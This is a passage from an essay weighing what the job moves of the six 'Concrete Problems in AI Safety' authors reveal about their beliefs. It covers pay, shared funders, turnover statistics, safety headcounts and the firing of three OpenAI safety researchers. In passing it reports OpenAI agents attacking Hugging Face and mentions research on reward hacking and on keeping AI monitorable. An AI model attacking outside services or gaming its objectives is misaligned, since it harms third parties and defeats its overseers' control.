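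Jay reported that Olah's fortune had passed $20 billion. If the company was worth $1.5 trillion at the time and he owned little else, his stake would have been about 1.3 per cent.

Money on this scale clearly influences where people work. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, spoke to five current and former DeepMind employees about the departures there. They mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. But money does not always decide the matter. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini project, left for OpenAI in June 2026 despite a deal reportedly worth billions, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.

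The timing of the six authors' moves limits how far money can explain them. Amodei and Olah founded Anthropic before it had a product, and Amodei's earlier move was to a nonprofit. Money better explains why people stay. A founder who came to think that Anthropic was making the world more dangerous would now have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to reconsider.

### Friends, funders and colleagues

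The authors who stayed in the field never moved very far from one another.

| Connection | Whom it links |
|---|---|
| Advising or working for Open Philanthropy | Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt |
| Grants from Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, where five of the six worked; Christiano's ARC; Steinhardt's research at Berkeley |
| Later papers together | Amodei and Christiano; Christiano and Schulman; Schulman and Steinhardt |
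| Anthropic | Amodei and Olah as founders; Schulman as an employee; Christiano as a trustee; Steinhardt through Transluce's donors and users |

In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky wrote that he wanted to help ARC and others draw up safety standards that the leading AI companies would accept. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of one of those companies. He later left Open Philanthropy, and in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* he gave his marriage as a reason to end any confusion about his role in its grants.

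People outside AI safety also follow colleagues to new employers, for reasons that need not involve safety. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed him.

Ties like these also reduce the amount of evidence the moves provide. Amodei and Olah left OpenAI together, and Christiano said their group's departure made it easier for him to leave, so the three departures are probably closer to one judgement on OpenAI than to three.

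### Ordinary turnover

AI researchers change employers often. The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Nolan reported that DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

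These ratios depend on hiring as well as departures, so they don't show how likely a given person is to leave. The history of one team gives a rough estimate. The AlphaFold2 paper, which came out in 2021, had 29 authors, and 13 of them have since left DeepMind. That is about 11 per cent a year, and at that rate about 70 per cent would leave within ten years.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors. Four of them had ordinary jobs in June 2016, and all four have since left those employers. The other two, Steinhardt and Christiano, were doctoral students, who have to leave eventually. If each of the four had a 70 per cent chance of leaving, independently of the others, the chance that all four would leave was about 24 per cent. Nolan singled out the AlphaFold team because its losses were heavy, so the usual rate may be lower. Still, four departures in ten years are not unusual enough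 to need a special explanation.

Even a researcher's choice of employer may be weak evidence of their beliefs. The Next Web cites industry analyses that put the flow of engineers between DeepMind and Anthropic at nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor, and many of those engineers presumably want to work on a successful product. Contracts also affect the timing. DeepMind has reportedly barred some researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months after they leave (Fortune, 2025), so a move may come long after the decision to make it, or never happen.

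### Where safety researchers work

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error* gives her count as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. Around 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

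A rougher count from September 2025 covers other employers as well. It rests on a list of organisations known for technical safety research, with staff numbers estimated mostly from their websites, and it comes to about 620 full-time researchers:

| Employer | Approximate number, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 90 |
| Universities | 130 |
| Government, nearly all at the UK's AI Security Institute | 50 |
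| Nonprofits and smaller companies | 350 |

About 500 more people worked on policy and other non-technical subjects.

OpenAI has 15 safety researchers in one count and 200 in the other, a gap too large for six months of hiring to explain. Olson's figure probably includes many people who do other kinds of safety work, such as preventing misuse of products. The 2025 list also missed people. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the center had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that many university researchers work on safety without calling it that. The share of safety researchers who work at frontier companies could therefore be about 15 per cent, or over 40 per cent if Olson's count for OpenAI replaces the lower one.

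The six are fairly typical in where they now work. Two of the five who remain in AI work at a frontier company, one at a smaller AI company, and two mainly at nonprofits or a university. Staying in the field is also common. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. Only 10 per cent of those alumni founded an organisation in the field, whereas four of the six did (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Steinhardt).

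Most safety researchers take the best job they are offered, which is often the only one. The six could usually choose among several employers or start their own organization, so their moves should be better evidence of what they believed than most researchers' moves are. For the same reason, their moves are a poor guide to what a new graduate should do.

### The case for working inside a frontier company

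Nicholas Carlini, who wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" with Steinhardt and Schulman, faced this choice when he left DeepMind in March 2025. He left because its leaders had made it hard to publish research on security flaws. He could join Anthropic, start a nonprofit that funders were interested in supporting, or apply for a university post. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, gave three reasons for choosing Anthropic. The most important was that he could influence the design of frontier models before their release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than supervising it, and he could leave a company after two months without wasting anybody's donation.

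Only the first of these is a belief about where safety research works best. An outsider could not have learned any of them just from seeing Carlini move from one AI company to another. He also warned, "Never trust a company completely", and committed for only a year.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argued that frontier companies are well placed to do some useful things, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models, sharing the evidence and supporting regulation. He also wanted to see first-hand how companies make the decisions he had been writing about.

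### Complicity and independence

Carlsmith raised strong objections to his own decision. He put the chance that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will otherwise do it.

An employee normally strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so a person who joins a company that does more harm than good should expect to do harm too, unless their own work is an exception. Carlsmith thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also thought some people's safety work was worthwhile even at companies he considered worse. One reader replied that his post read like a full justification for turning the job down, and suggested that he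 work toward an international treaty instead.

The reader's objection seems too quick. Even if governments agree to delay advanced AI, somebody has to work out how to make it safe, since a delay is useful mainly for the research people do in the meantime. But this is a reason to do safety research in general, and a reason to do it at Anthropic only where outsiders lack the necessary access. Carlsmith's project, deciding how Claude should behave, plainly has to happen at Anthropic, but much interpretability research can now be done elsewhere.

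He also worried that Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise the company, and leave other organisations short of staff. He had no real answer to this and said he was going anyway. To protect his own independence, he planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

Alex Turner reached the opposite conclusion after trying to influence Google DeepMind from inside. He was a research scientist there when the Pentagon asked AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) says he wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees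 reviewed it, and Turner heard nothing more. A few weeks later he learned from a group chat that Google had signed a deal with reportedly even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's.

He resigned in June 2026 with no other job to go to. He argued that if employees could not win a single binding condition on an issue this clear, they should "stop telling ourselves that a seat at the table works". He wanted binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

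Turner's experience is strong evidence about one kind of decision at one company. It is weaker evidence about research, since a scientist who can't stop a military contract may still improve how a company trains its models. Turner also admits that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. But the decisions that worry safety researchers most, such as whether to release or pause a profitable model, seem to resemble the Pentagon contract more than a choice of training method.

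### Limits on what employees can say

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic, which few new employees can do. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there, but he can write about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected some informal pressure, and said he would treat serious interference as a strong reason to leave.

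Events at OpenAI made the question more pressing that autumn. In early October 2026, the company announced that it had parted ways with three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. In a published letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they warned that how the company had talked about their dismissals was discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

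Chan (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

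OpenAI did not specify what the three had shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Either way, OpenAI employees who talk to outside evaluators as part of their job may now have a reason to tell them less, and the evaluators depend on these employees. Anthropic, by contrast, kept Hubinger and Marks after they publicly doubted its plans, although they were expressing opinions, not sharing documents with outsiders.

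These arguments don't apply equally to all six. Amodei decides what Anthropic's employees may publish, so the case for working inside a company can hold for him but not for someone he hires, who has to sign a confidentiality agreement and doesn't have that authority.

### What the authors said at the time

The reason someone gives at the time of a move is usually more reliable than one they give years later, when they know how things turned out. But departure notes are still a poor source, because people rarely criticize an employer whose goodwill they may need.

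Christiano gave the best explanation, in 2021, within about three months of leaving OpenAI. He said that his friends' departure had influenced him and that he had a doubt about one of his own reasons, which someone trying to look principled would have left out.

Amodei's 2020 memo is good evidence that he objected to OpenAI's commercial direction, because he wrote it inside OpenAI before he had a rival company to promote. But the terms he gave Altman for staying would not have changed that direction, so his quarrel with Brockman must have mattered too.

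In his founding letter for Transluce, Steinhardt gave a direct reason for working outside companies, though the letter also promoted Transluce. He said much less about choosing Berkeley. Schulman said he joined Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, then left for an opportunity he did not describe. Olah explained convincingly why he left Google, but only three years afterwards, and he hardly explained why he left OpenAI. Mané gave no account of his moves.

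### Whether the research changed

If a researcher keeps working on the same problem and moves somewhere that provides something the work requires, their beliefs about the research are a natural explanation for the move. If the research changes to suit the new employer, they may have chosen the employer first, unless they had announced the change beforehand.

| Author | Main problem since 2016 | Where they pursued it | What the place supplied |
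|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Learning from human judgements; later, making frontier models safe | OpenAI; Anthropic | Large language models; control of a company |
| Olah | Interpretability | Google Brain; OpenAI; Anthropic | Freedom and a team; later, Claude's weights |
| Steinhardt | Reward hacking and distributional shift; later, auditing AI agents | Berkeley; Transluce | Students and public data; later, engineers and some independence |
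| Christiano | Supervising AI on tasks people can't judge unaided | OpenAI; ARC | Models and paid judges; later, time for theory |
| Schulman | Reinforcement learning and post-training | OpenAI; Thinking Machines | Products with many users; later, open models to customise |
| Mané | Attacks on image classifiers | Google Brain | Colleagues who worked on image models |

Olah has been the most consistent, pursuing one problem at three companies. But for years he studied a public image model that he could have worked on almost anywhere, so only his later work at Anthropic clearly depended on where he worked. Christiano also stayed with one problem, though he changed his method completely when he left OpenAI, as he had said he would.

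Schulman's second move is the weakest evidence of what he believed, unless customising AI counts as alignment work. He had gone to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, but he returned to post-training at Thinking Machines. Steinhardt went from studying simulators to studying the records of commercial agents, but in both he looked for systems that score well by doing the wrong thing.

Amodei's role has changed the most, from designing experiments in 2016 to running a company now. This is consistent with his stated belief that safety depends on how the leading companies behave, but it is equally consistent with simply wanting to run a company.

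### What they gave up

People are more believable when they give something up to act on their beliefs. Turner gave up his income. None of the six has clearly done the same, though Christiano came close in 2021, when he left a team at OpenAI to work alone at a nonprofit that had very little money. Even before anyone knew what Anthropic's shares would be worth, he was choosing less pay, fewer colleagues and no models to work with. He later gave up his place on Anthropic's Trust to work for the government.

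Since 2019, Steinhardt has passed up industry pay and the computing power that he said his field increasingly required. In return he has had a professor's job security, and he may simply like universities.

Schulman left OpenAI, which he had helped to found, and then left Anthropic 21 months before its shares began trading. Companies usually hand over employees' shares over about four years, so he probably lost most of whatever Anthropic had granted him. He is therefore unlikely to have been motivated by Anthropic's shares. That doesn't show he left for the sake of safety, because Thinking Machines offered him a senior post and was soon worth billions.

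Amodei and Olah gave up secure jobs at a company backed by Microsoft and took a large risk that turned out extremely well. Taking that risk shows that they badly wanted to leave or to build something new, but it doesn't show which, or why, since Amodei would have given up the same job whether he wanted to get away from Brockman or to make AI safer.
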